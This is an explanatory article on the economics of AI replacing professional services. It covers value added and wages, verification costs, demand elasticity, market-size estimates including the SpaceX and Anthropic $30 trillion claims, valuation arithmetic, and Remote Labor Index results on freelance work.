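# Can AI Replace Professional Services, and What Happens to Revenue and Wages If It Does?

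## What it means for AI to replace a paid service

Professional services are skilled office work that firms sell to clients. They include legal work, consulting, accounting, IT services and business-process outsourcing (BPO), which means paying another company to run routine office work such as customer support, payroll or claims handling. Software is a product, but it competes for the same budgets because a company with invoices to process can hire clerks, pay an outsourcing firm or buy a program. AI systems are now another option because they can draft a contract, answer a customer or write the program. The companies that sell them want some of the trillions of dollars a year that now go to service firms and their staff.

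Changes in that revenue and changes in the wages paid from it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. An AI company can take a client from a law firm and earn far less from that client than the firm did. An industry can also keep its sales steady while half of the work people do in it disappears. Basic accounting and price theory explain how both can happen.

### One invoice

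Suppose a manufacturer is buying a smaller company and hires a law firm to go through the target's contracts. The law firm sends an invoice for $100,000. Out of that it pays $20,000 to an outsourced document-review contractor and $10,000 to a software company, and the contractor pays the same software company $4,000. Leaving taxes aside, and with invented but plausible figures, the money splits like this:

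| Firm | Revenue | Purchases from other firms | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $48,000 | $22,000 |
| Review contractor | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Software company | $14,000 | $0 | $14,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $134,000 | $34,000 | $100,000 | $67,000 | $33,000 |

Revenue is what a firm's customers pay it. Value added is revenue minus what the firm buys from other firms, and it is the part that can become wages or profit. The three firms report $134,000 of revenue in total, but the client paid only $100,000. The other $34,000 comes from payments between the firms, which count again as revenue for the firm that receives them. The contractor's $4,000 software bill is counted in the revenue of all three. Value added counts each dollar once, so that column sums to the $100,000 invoice. The US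 Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, illustrates this double counting with a birthday cake, whose eggs count in the farmer's sales and again in the baker's.

This matters for estimates of AI's total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every possible customer. In this example, adding legal, outsourcing and software revenue gives $134,000. The seller of an AI system that did the whole review could charge at most $100,000, and the client would have little reason to switch without a lower price.

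The real proportions are close to the invented ones. American firms in professional, scientific and technical services had sales of $3.85 trillion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry*. This group includes law, accounting, consulting and IT services but excludes most call centres and packaged software. Its value added was $2.59 trillion, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* series for the industry. BEA's *Compensation of employees* shows that employees received $1.68 trillion in 2025, about 68% of that year's value added, or 46 cents of each dollar of sales. These shares slightly understate what people are paid for their work, because partners in law and accounting firms take their pay as a share of profit.

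### When a buyer switches

Substitution means a buyer uses AI to get a result that used to come from people or a service firm. The switch makes sense only if AI's all-in cost is below the human price, the buyer accepts the quality, and someone can bear the liability if the work is wrong. All-in cost is the price of the AI output plus the cost of integration, checking and errors.

Replacing a paid service is a much harder test for AI than doing the task. A 2023 OpenAI paper found that 80% of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks "exposed" to AI, according to the magazine The Argument. The economist Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that exposure measures AI's capacity to be involved in a job, not the share of the job that a firm could automate away. Readers tend to mistake such figures for forecasts of job losses.

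A formula from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the cost side concrete. Write C_a for the cost of running the AI, C_v for the cost of checking its output and C_w for the cost of a person doing the task. Let p be the chance that the AI gets it right and φ the chance that the check catches an error. Handing the task to AI then costs

C_a + C_v + (1 − p) × φ × C_w

where the last term is there because a person has to redo the work whenever the check finds a mistake.

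Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 to review a contract. An AI does the review for $20, and a lawyer spends $300 of time checking it. If the AI is wrong one time in five and the check catches nine errors in ten, redoing the work adds an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $180, for a total of $500. But 2% of the reviews still go out with an uncaught mistake. If each of those mistakes costs $40,000, they add an average of $800 per review, which brings the total to $1,300. A lawyer working alone who misses a mistake once in 200 reviews costs $1,200, including $200 for mistakes, and so is cheaper even though the AI's price is fifty times lower than the lawyer's. Making the AI free would only reduce the total for an AI review to $1,280, but halving its error rate would reduce it to $810, making it cheaper than the lawyer.

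Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base their theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* on this gap. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They use the model to explain why early AI products clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues similarly that in professional work, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) lower the cost of producing a work product more than they lower the cost of defending it to somebody who asks.

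Catalini and colleagues assume that human checking is slow; they do not measure it. *Redrawing the AI Map* allows that this obstacle should shrink wherever checking is hard only because nobody has yet built tools for it. Code that can be run through a test suite is already easier to check than a legal opinion. Catalini and colleagues warn that if one AI checks another to save time, the two may share blind spots, so a clean check creates false confidence. That warning seems right, but it is more a reason to measure how often the two fail together than to rule the method out.

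The switch may also be abrupt. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever agent, human or AI, has the lower risk-adjusted cost. The risks include errors, absence and turnover for humans, and unreliability, regulatory breaches and reputational damage for AI. Unless a rule keeps some minimum of people involved, the whole task moves to AI as soon as AI becomes the cheaper option. Steady improvement in AI can therefore lead to no substitution for years and then a lot of it. The model also spreads the fixed cost of an AI system over the number of times the organisation uses it, so a company with 100,000 insurance claims a year would switch well before one with 500. It takes this volume of work as given.

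Liability can prevent a switch to AI even when the switch would save money. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, lawyers submitted court papers with citations made up by an AI system. Federal courts sanctioned the attorneys in such cases and, as *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) notes, placed responsibility on the person who submits the document. Suing the AI company instead is often no use, because *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI providers commonly disclaim consequential damages. Organisations respond by keeping a human signature in the process, which reduces the saving.

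Xu and colleagues propose insurance as a solution. They argue that automation is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the combined cost of the premium, controls and remaining risk. Such insurance is hard to price because the same agent can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial workflow. In their simulated portfolio, a flat premium made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and gave some financial users an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. They conclude that an insurer could cover an agent in a defined role with limited permissions and a comparable track record, but not a general-purpose agent as such. Clients who hire a law firm are partly paying for someone to hold responsible if the work goes wrong, so an AI vendor would have to accept that responsibility to charge the full fee.

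In practice, a buyer may replace most of a team and keep the rest. The economist Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 people. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people plus AI could now do most of what the office did in his time. This is one informed person's judgment, and he distinguishes reproducing past work from deciding what to do next. If he is right, the same output would take about 70% less human labour.

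### What a price cut does to revenue and to hours

Whether a 70% drop in labour per report means a 70% drop in jobs depends on how many more reports people buy when the price falls. Price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price P, quantity is proportional to P^(−ε), and revenue, which is price times quantity, is proportional to P^(1−ε). A price cut therefore reduces revenue if ε is below 1, increases it if ε is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if ε is exactly 1.

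Now let AI cut the price of a service by 80% and the human hours in each unit by 90%. The new price is a fifth of the old one, so the quantity sold goes up by a factor of 5^ε, and each unit carries a tenth of the old hours. As multiples of the starting values:

| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Revenue | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 11.18 | 2.24 | 1.12 |

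At an elasticity of 1, the industry's revenue stays the same but human hours fall by half. Hours fall by half relative to revenue at every elasticity, because hours per unit dropped to a tenth and the price only to a fifth. To restore the original hours, the industry has to sell ten times as many units, which takes an elasticity of about 1.43 (ln 10 divided by ln 5). Between 1 and 1.43, revenue rises but the industry needs fewer workers. Hours fall further if firms keep more of the savings. If the price falls by only half while hours per unit still fall 90%, an elasticity of 1 leaves hours at a fifth of their original level.

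A 90% cut would mean near-complete substitution, and AI used as an assistant has had much smaller effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15 to 30%, or 13 to 23% fewer hours per unit. At that scale, too, employment rises if demand grows faster than productivity, and otherwise it falls.

Elasticities also change over time, which the formula doesn't account for. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) examines two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Jobs in these industries grew along with productivity for a century or more because demand was highly elastic. People who had owned very little cloth, for example, bought a lot more when it got cheap. Once demand was satiated, further productivity gains cut employment. So the important thing to know about a professional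 service is how much of it people currently go without. Many households never see a lawyer and might use one if legal help were cheaper, but the White House probably doesn't want three and a half times as many economic memos.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI "workers" compete with people for jobs. There too, the outcome depends mostly on the elasticity of demand. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 with an elasticity of 4, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases. The result at 1.5 is much worse than in the same row of the table above, but the two aren't directly comparable because AI applicants in the simulation can also fill newly created jobs. Of the 21.6 jobs that people lose in an average run at the low elasticity, 13.0 come from hiring that never happens and 8.6 from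 layoffs. This matters for reading real data, because a count of layoffs alone would miss most of the lost jobs.

### Where a saved dollar goes

A dollar the manufacturer used to spend on human hours of legal work can instead become profit for the manufacturer, lower prices for its customers, revenue for the AI vendor, or higher pay for the people who still do the work.

Which of the first two happens depends on competition among clients. If only this manufacturer saves on legal fees, it can keep the dollar. If all its rivals save the same amount and they compete on price, the dollar goes to the machines' buyers through lower prices.

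But clients may not receive the savings from AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a premium law firm and a cheaper challenger, whose lawyers may use AI on "flexible" legal matters but not on "restricted" ones. When AI improves the challenger's service, the challenger draws away the flexible, price-sensitive work. The premium firm is left with clients who care less about price, so its most profitable markup rises. If the premium firm adopts AI too, its costs fall, which pushes its prices down. Lower production costs therefore do not necessarily reduce the client's bill. Any savings the firm keeps go to the people who remain, above all the partners. In a firm with outside shareholders, they would appear as profit instead. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar shift across the economy, towards people who can verify AI output and take responsibility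 for it.

The vendor's share also depends on the price elasticity of demand for AI, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, compared cheap and expensive tasks among its business customers. Its preliminary estimate was that a 10% cut in the cost of a task would raise use by only about 3%, in which case every price cut would reduce revenue. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for companies on a panel run by the payments firm Ramp. Their use of tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors bill, rose 11.1 times and their spending rose 4.7 times. But the Ramp figures follow companies over a period when the models improved and more staff began using them, so they don't isolate the effect of price. Neither source estimates how much more legal advice people would buy if it became cheaper.

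The elasticity of demand for the service determines how much money leaves the industry. At an elasticity of 0.5, clients keep 55 cents of every dollar they used to spend. At 1, they keep nothing because they spend all their savings on more of the service. In that case, if hourly pay stayed the same, the $67,000 of wages in the original invoice would fall to $33,500, and the other $33,500 would have to go to the AI vendor, the firms' owners or the remaining staff.

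Who gets the dollar matters for the rest of the economy because people spend different shares of what they receive. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.8 for a laid-off paralegal and 0.3 for a shareholder. Moving a dollar from the paralegal to the shareholder then cuts household spending by 50 cents. If the dollar instead reaches ordinary shoppers through lower prices, and they also spend 80 cents of it, household spending doesn't change.

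If the paralegal finds other work that replaces 60% of the lost wage, the paralegal's spending falls by 32 cents, the shareholder's rises by 30, and the total barely changes. So income replacement, the share of lost wages that a new job, benefits or other income makes up, affects total spending at least as much as the difference between workers' and shareholders' spending habits. That difference may be modest in American professional services, where the average full-time employee earned $134,864 in 2024, according to BEA's *Wage and salary accruals per full-time equivalent employee*. People on that sort of pay can usually save some of it. Companies spend too, and an AI vendor that puts its revenue into data centres is paying builders and electricians. Some economists worry about demand feedback, the effect of displaced workers' lower spending on the sales of firms in general, because no single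 firm has much reason to consider it when it automates.

### Why new work has usually appeared

Replacing lost income on any scale requires new jobs, and the task framework is the standard account of where they come from. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises output and therefore demand for the tasks people still do. Demand for labour also rises when new tasks are created in which people have an advantage. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, this reinstatement effect always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees as wages and benefits. *AI and jobs. A review of theory,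 estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples of new jobs.

In this framework, the worst case for workers is a technology that is barely good enough to replace them, which economists call "so-so automation". If the AI contract review had cost $1,190 against the lawyer's $1,200, the lawyer would lose the job and the client would save only $10, which creates little demand for anything else. A $100 review would displace the same lawyer but leave the client $1,100 to spend on other things.

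The long record is encouraging. Autor and colleagues (2024) linked eight decades of new job titles to US census records and found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises. But employment growth was slower in the thirty years before Acemoglu and Restrepo's study. They attribute this to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

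*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) measured workers' exposure to new technology over almost two centuries and found that twentieth-century progress consistently raised demand for occupations with more education and higher pay. Lawyers, accountants and programmers belong to that group. Machines have mostly taken over other people's tasks, so these professionals' past experience is not much of a guide to what happens when machines take over theirs. The framework also leaves the outcome open, because reinstatement works only if people are better or cheaper than AI at the new tasks, and a system that learns new office work quickly could take over many of those too.

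Even if the new work arrives, it may arrive late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models AI as reducing the labour that existing products need and making new products worth starting, but the new products take time to develop. In the main version, hired hours dip by 0.07% at first and take about 4.1 years to return to where they would have been without AI. The dip is tiny, and the order of events is more informative than its size. Under a different assumption about preferences, hours are still 0.57% below the no-AI level after fifteen years, even though people consume more.

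## How large the markets are, and the $30 trillion claims

Buyers worldwide spend roughly $5 trillion a year on business software, IT services, legal services, management consulting, accounting and business process outsourcing. In 2026, while preparing to go public, SpaceX, whose main AI business is the developer xAI, claimed a total addressable market for AI of $28.5 trillion. Anthropic, also preparing to go public, reportedly planned to claim more than $30 trillion. Those figures are far above $5 trillion mainly because they include work that companies do with their own staff.

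### What buyers pay now

No single agency measures all six markets. The table below combines 2026 forecasts from Gartner, a research firm that tracks technology spending, with US Census Bureau surveys of service firms from about 2022. Where neither gives a world total, the table uses commercial market reports from about 2024, which are less reliable. Apart from Gartner's forecasts, the figures are rough and can be trusted only to the first digit.

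| Market | World, $ trillion | US, $ trillion | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | 1.4 | – | Gartner | Spending on software, including subscriptions |
| IT services | 1.9 | 0.6 | Gartner; Census Bureau | World: designing, building and running IT, plus outsourced business processes. US: sales of computer systems design firms |
| Legal services | 1.0 | 0.4 | Market reports; Census Bureau | Fees of law firms and other legal service firms |
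| Management consulting | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3 | Market reports; Census Bureau | World: mostly strategy and operations. US: also personnel, marketing and logistics advice |
| Accounting | 0.6 | 0.2 | Market reports; Census Bureau | Audit, tax and bookkeeping; the US figure includes payroll services |
| BPO | 0.3 | – | Market reports | Outsourced customer support, payroll, claims and similar work |

The software figure has some outside support. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin puts business software spending outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

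The service figures are harder to establish because one contract can belong to several markets. If a consulting firm redesigns an insurer's claims department, installs new software there and then runs the department for five years, one researcher might count the whole contract as consulting, another as IT services and a third as BPO. Gartner's definition of IT services includes outsourced business processes, so adding a separate BPO figure counts most of that work twice. American statistical agencies have no BPO category and classify call centres under administrative support and payroll firms under accounting.

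Estimates of the consulting market's size depend heavily on how consulting is defined. The world estimate in the table is barely above the American one, which can't be right if both measure the same thing. The Census Bureau counts thousands of small advisers whom the market reports largely ignore.

The six world figures add up to about $5.5 trillion. Gartner's IT services figure already includes BPO, so counting BPO only once leaves a little over $5.2 trillion. The IT services figure also includes some of the consulting, and some of the software spending comes from law firms and consultancies that pass the cost on to their clients. Nobody publishes the figures needed to remove those overlaps exactly, but about $5 trillion is a reasonable total.

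### The wage bill beside it

The total leaves out in-house staff. When a bank's own lawyer reviews a contract, no law firm sends an invoice, so the work isn't counted in any of the six markets, even though AI could do it.

American professional service firms paid their employees $1.68 trillion in 2025. That figure includes engineers, researchers and receptionists, but not lawyers who work for banks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also groups workers by occupation, regardless of employer. Its figures for 2023 imply about $1.7 trillion in wages for business, finance, computing and legal occupations, and another $0.9 trillion for office support such as clerks and customer service staff. The first two totals cover different groups of people and are close only by coincidence.

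American office work of the kind sold in these markets costs about $2.6 trillion a year in wages, or about $3.6 trillion with benefits, which usually add roughly 40%. Scaling the larger figure up by GDP gives a crude world total of about $13 trillion. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) gives world GDP as $120 trillion and quotes a figure of $32.5 trillion for the United States. The world total is probably too high because poorer countries have a smaller share of their workers in offices, though pay has risen since 2023, which would raise the estimate.

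Counting in-house staff is legitimate and makes the pool of work two or three times the size shown in the market table. But the total is still less than half of $30 trillion.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic claimed

In May 2026, before its shares went on sale, SpaceX published an estimate of $28.5 trillion for its market, which it called the "largest actionable" in "human history". AI accounted for $26.5 trillion of that, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, and rockets, satellites and everything else made up the rest. SpaceX attributed $22.7 trillion to AI applications for businesses, about 16 times what Gartner expects the world to spend on software this year.

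Anthropic's number comes from an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report that cited people familiar with the company's plans. They said Anthropic started from all the work AI models could complete, instead of an existing category such as software or cloud computing. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, explained the reasoning to Nolan. If Claude does a programmer's work from start to finish, he said, the TAM is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

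At the time, Anthropic had not published the figure, and the Journal's sources said it might change. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026), a news story about the filing, covers revenue, losses, computing costs and marketing but gives no TAM. A news story can omit a number from a long filing, so this doesn't settle whether Anthropic made the claim formally. The $30 trillion is best treated as a figure Anthropic reportedly planned to use in a sales pitch.

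SpaceX's and Anthropic's figures also can't be added together, because both companies would be selling AI to many of the same businesses to do the same work, as would OpenAI and Google.

### Testing the $30 trillion

A $30 trillion market for work would equal nearly half of all the income that people get from working. Workers worldwide, including the self-employed, receive a little over half of GDP, according to the International Labour Organization, which is about $62 trillion out of $120 trillion. Many of them farm, build, cook, drive or look after patients. AI that controls robots could eventually do some of those jobs, but for office work alone to reach $30 trillion, the estimate above would have to be too low by more than half.

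Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion figure absurd because it nearly equals American GDP. Anthropic sells to the whole world, though, which weakens his comparison. The Next Web compares the figure with the $2.4 trillion that 191 listed American technology companies earned last year. That comparison is also limited, because a company that sells finished work can in principle be paid from budgets that were never open to software sellers.

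A more serious problem is that the method values work at what people now charge for it, but buyers switch to AI mainly because it costs less. If AI did all $30 trillion of the work and buyers wanted no more of it than before, sellers would earn $15 trillion at half the human price and $6 trillion at a fifth. In the earlier contract review example, the lawyer charged $1,000 and the AI cost $20. At that ratio, AI would bring in $600 billion for work that now costs $30 trillion, less than half of what the world spends on business software.

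An AI seller with no competitors might be able to charge close to the human price, less a discount to cover the buyer's checking, integration and risk of errors. Competition pushes the price further down, towards the cost of running the model. Brunicki expects pressure on Anthropic from companies that use specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, expects the market to divide (Damodaran, 2026, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*). He predicts that the costs of basic AI products will fall, favouring the cheapest suppliers. He thinks products that replace highly paid labour could keep higher prices for longer, especially if they depend on a client's own data. Legal and consulting work might belong in the second group, and routine customer support in the first.

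Cheaper work can also bring in new orders. If buyers respond strongly enough, revenue can rise after a price cut, as the elasticity example in the previous section showed. AI companies could therefore, in principle, earn more than today's wage bill. Someone who would never pay a lawyer $400 to check a lease might pay an AI company $5, and that $5 isn't part of current wages or law firm revenue. A TAM that included such purchases would need an estimate of demand at the lower price, which can't be found by adding up current wages.

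### What a ceiling is good for

Defenders of total addressable market (TAM) figures usually say they aren't forecasts, since no company expects to win every customer. Anthropic has projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web. That would be less than 1% of $30 trillion.

Brunicki thinks professional investors will treat the number as a kind of mission statement and build their own models from contracts, products and likely sales. Investors can also learn from the number what sort of company they are buying. Anthropic's market is around $1.4 trillion if it sells software but much larger if it sells work, and the larger market makes very heavy spending on data centres easier to justify.

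This is a fair defence, and Uber's history partly supports it. In 2019 Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion, based on the mileage of every private car and all public transport worldwide. Its 2024 revenue was $44 billion, again less than 1% of that market, yet it had become large and profitable. WeWork claimed a $3 trillion market in the same period and abandoned its share offering. Neither estimate would have helped an investor predict which company would do better.

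An upper limit on market size is useful when it rules out some valuations. If Anthropic's market were $100 billion, nobody could sensibly value the company at $2 trillion. A limit of $30 trillion rules out almost no valuation, and Brunicki warns that small investors may take the figure at face value. Damodaran had already told the Journal that the AI part of SpaceX's estimate was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". In August he called a $22 trillion total addressable market for AI "fiction".

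### The revenue that share prices require

Damodaran prefers to start from a company's current price and work backwards to how much it must eventually sell to give investors a normal return.

Let V be the company's value today, r the yearly return investors require and T the number of years until the business matures. If the company pays nothing out in the meantime, it must be worth V(1 + r)^T at the end. Let R be its yearly revenue by then, m the share of revenue it keeps as operating profit after tax, and g the rate at which it grows from then on. A standard approximation values a mature business at mR / (r − g), provided it can pay out its profit. Setting the two values equal gives

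R = V × (1 + r)^T × (r − g) / m

Damodaran tested a $2 trillion value for Anthropic, the price then rumoured for its share offering. Assuming a generous 30% margin and a required return of 10% a year, he found that the company would need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if that takes fifteen. The formula gives both results if growth after the market matures is 3% a year. In the ten-year case, $2 trillion grows at 10% a year to $5.19 trillion, and $5.19 trillion × (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.30 = $1.21 trillion.

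Investors want a return for every extra year they wait, so a longer wait raises the revenue the company needs. The profit margin matters just as much. If competition holds it to 20%, the revenue required after ten years rises to $1.8 trillion, more than the world now spends on business software. If AI prices fall and demand doesn't respond, the company earns less from each task. If its costs don't fall as fast as its prices, its margin also shrinks, and it needs more revenue to justify the same share price.

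He did the same calculation for the whole industry, assuming a combined valuation of $5 trillion and a margin of 20%. AI companies together would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after fifteen. (The formula gives $4.5 trillion and $7.3 trillion with the assumptions used above, so he presumably required a slightly higher return from the industry.) He considers the $5 trillion valuation conservative because venture capitalists have also valued hundreds of smaller AI companies highly.

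Anthropic first set an IPO range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). It listed on November 19 at $83. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly put its value above $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Scaling from the earlier range, the closing price valued Anthropic at around $1.7 trillion. On Damodaran's assumptions, it would need about $1.05 trillion of revenue in ten years to justify that value, so the lower price changes the conclusion little.

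The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50%, to justify the $965 billion valuation from its latest private financing. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for Anthropic are mostly computing. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter and estimated that the company's fair value would drop by 70 to 81% if the margin fell below 35%.

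Reports differ on when Anthropic aims to reach nearly $200 billion of revenue. The Next Web says 2028, but Nolan describes it as an ambition for the end of the decade. If the target is for 2028, revenue would then have to grow by 31 to 50% a year to reach PitchBook's range in 2030. If it is for 2030, it falls at least 40% short of what PitchBook thought necessary for a valuation well below the one Anthropic got in November.

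### What AI companies earn so far

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Of the 2026 total, $17.0 billion came in the third quarter. News reports usually give the annualised run rate instead, which projects a recent month or so of revenue over a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion at the end of July. Sacra estimates $80 billion for October. The July figure fits the company's accounts, since four times third-quarter revenue is $68 billion.

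*Anthropic's Opportunity is Theirs to Lose* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July. Even if OpenAI's revenue has only held steady since then, Anthropic's growth would have raised the total to between $115 billion and $135 billion by October.

This is a minimum for the industry, because it leaves out Google's own models, the Chinese developers and many smaller sellers. But adding up every company's reported AI revenue would overstate the total. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so two companies may report revenue from the same customer payment. Those three companies also sell computing power to Anthropic, so an industry total that includes chips and data centres would count the same dollar again,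 as happened with the law firm's and the contractor's software bills in the invoice example.

Setting these figures beside Damodaran's gives the growth that the valuations require:

| | Run rate in 2026 | Needed in 10 years | Yearly growth | Needed in 15 years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, valued at $2 trillion | $80 billion (October) | $1.2 trillion | 31% | $2 trillion | 24% |
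| All AI companies, valued at $5 trillion | $100 billion (July, two companies) | $5 trillion | 48% | $8 trillion | 34% |

The industry growth rates are somewhat too high because the starting point covers only two sellers. None of these rates looks extraordinary by the standards of 2026. Anthropic's run rate grew almost ninefold in ten months, and at that pace it would pass $1.2 trillion before the end of 2028. Existing customers also seem to have room to spend more. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that spending made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter.

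But Damodaran is right that fast growth last year doesn't justify buying shares at any price. A company with $600 billion in annual sales will find it much harder to sustain 31% growth than one with $80 billion. Fried also reports that Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, about 19 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Many of the contracts require minimum payments even if the capacity goes unused, though either side can cancel the large SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice.

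### How much work that revenue would replace

The $5 trillion that Damodaran's calculation requires from the AI industry happens to be about what buyers now spend across the six markets in the table. If AI companies did all of that work at a fifth of today's price, and buyers wanted the same amount of it, they would earn $1 trillion, which is less than Anthropic alone would need.

The rest would have to come from new demand or from work that companies now do in-house. Suppose instead that all $5 trillion of AI revenue came from replacing people. If AI charged a fifth of the human price, it would be doing work that would have cost $25 trillion in human pay. If it charged half, that figure would be $10 trillion. If the world economy grows by 5% a year, including inflation, and workers keep their present share, they would be earning about $102 trillion a year ten years from now. AI would then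 be doing work worth about a quarter of that in the first case and a tenth in the second.

These are upper estimates of displacement, because some AI revenue will come from things nobody pays people to do now. People already pay for chatbots to answer questions they would never have taken to a professional. AI companies may also take money from software companies, whose costs include much besides wages. The share prices may also be too high, in which case the industry would not need the $5 trillion.

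The calculation does show that the lower the price of AI, the more human work it has to replace to reach a given revenue target, and the larger the social consequences. A company that charges half the human wage has to replace two dollars of human work for each dollar it earns, while one that charges a fifth has to replace five. Damodaran writes that the scenarios in which AI companies sell the most are also the ones in which many people lose their jobs, including highly paid ones.

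## Freelance projects: what AI can complete and what buyers then spend

Freelancers sell their work one project at a time, usually with a written brief and an agreed price. Many find clients on online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, which keep a fee from each payment. Each project is a single purchase, whereas a law firm's yearly bill to a bank covers hundreds of tasks. Researchers can therefore give the same brief to an AI system, ask whether a client would accept the result, and compare the costs. They can also use payment records to see whether companies that start buying AI stop buying freelance work.

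In October 2025, the best AI agent could complete only one in forty projects from a broad sample of freelance work. Yet by the middle of that year, more than half of the freelance marketplace clients in one set of American payment data had already stopped using the marketplaces.

### Whether a client would accept the work

The one-in-forty result comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers, bought samples of their past work, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checks. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished product. The work includes 3D product models, architectural drawings, animation, audio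 editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreeing is easy when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the AI's work becomes more complex.

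In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. The professionals' work on all the projects was worth $143,991, and the projects Manus succeeded on accounted for $1,720 of that. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

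The top score has since risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July 2026 and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to the news site The Decoder, the 16.1% covers only the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had judged before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%. Models released since these tests, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, would probably do better.

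The rise reflects larger budgets and an added review step as well as better models. In 2025 an agent could spend up to $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each draft until it found no more problems or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety plans to study the effect of spending more, but for now nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the larger budgets.

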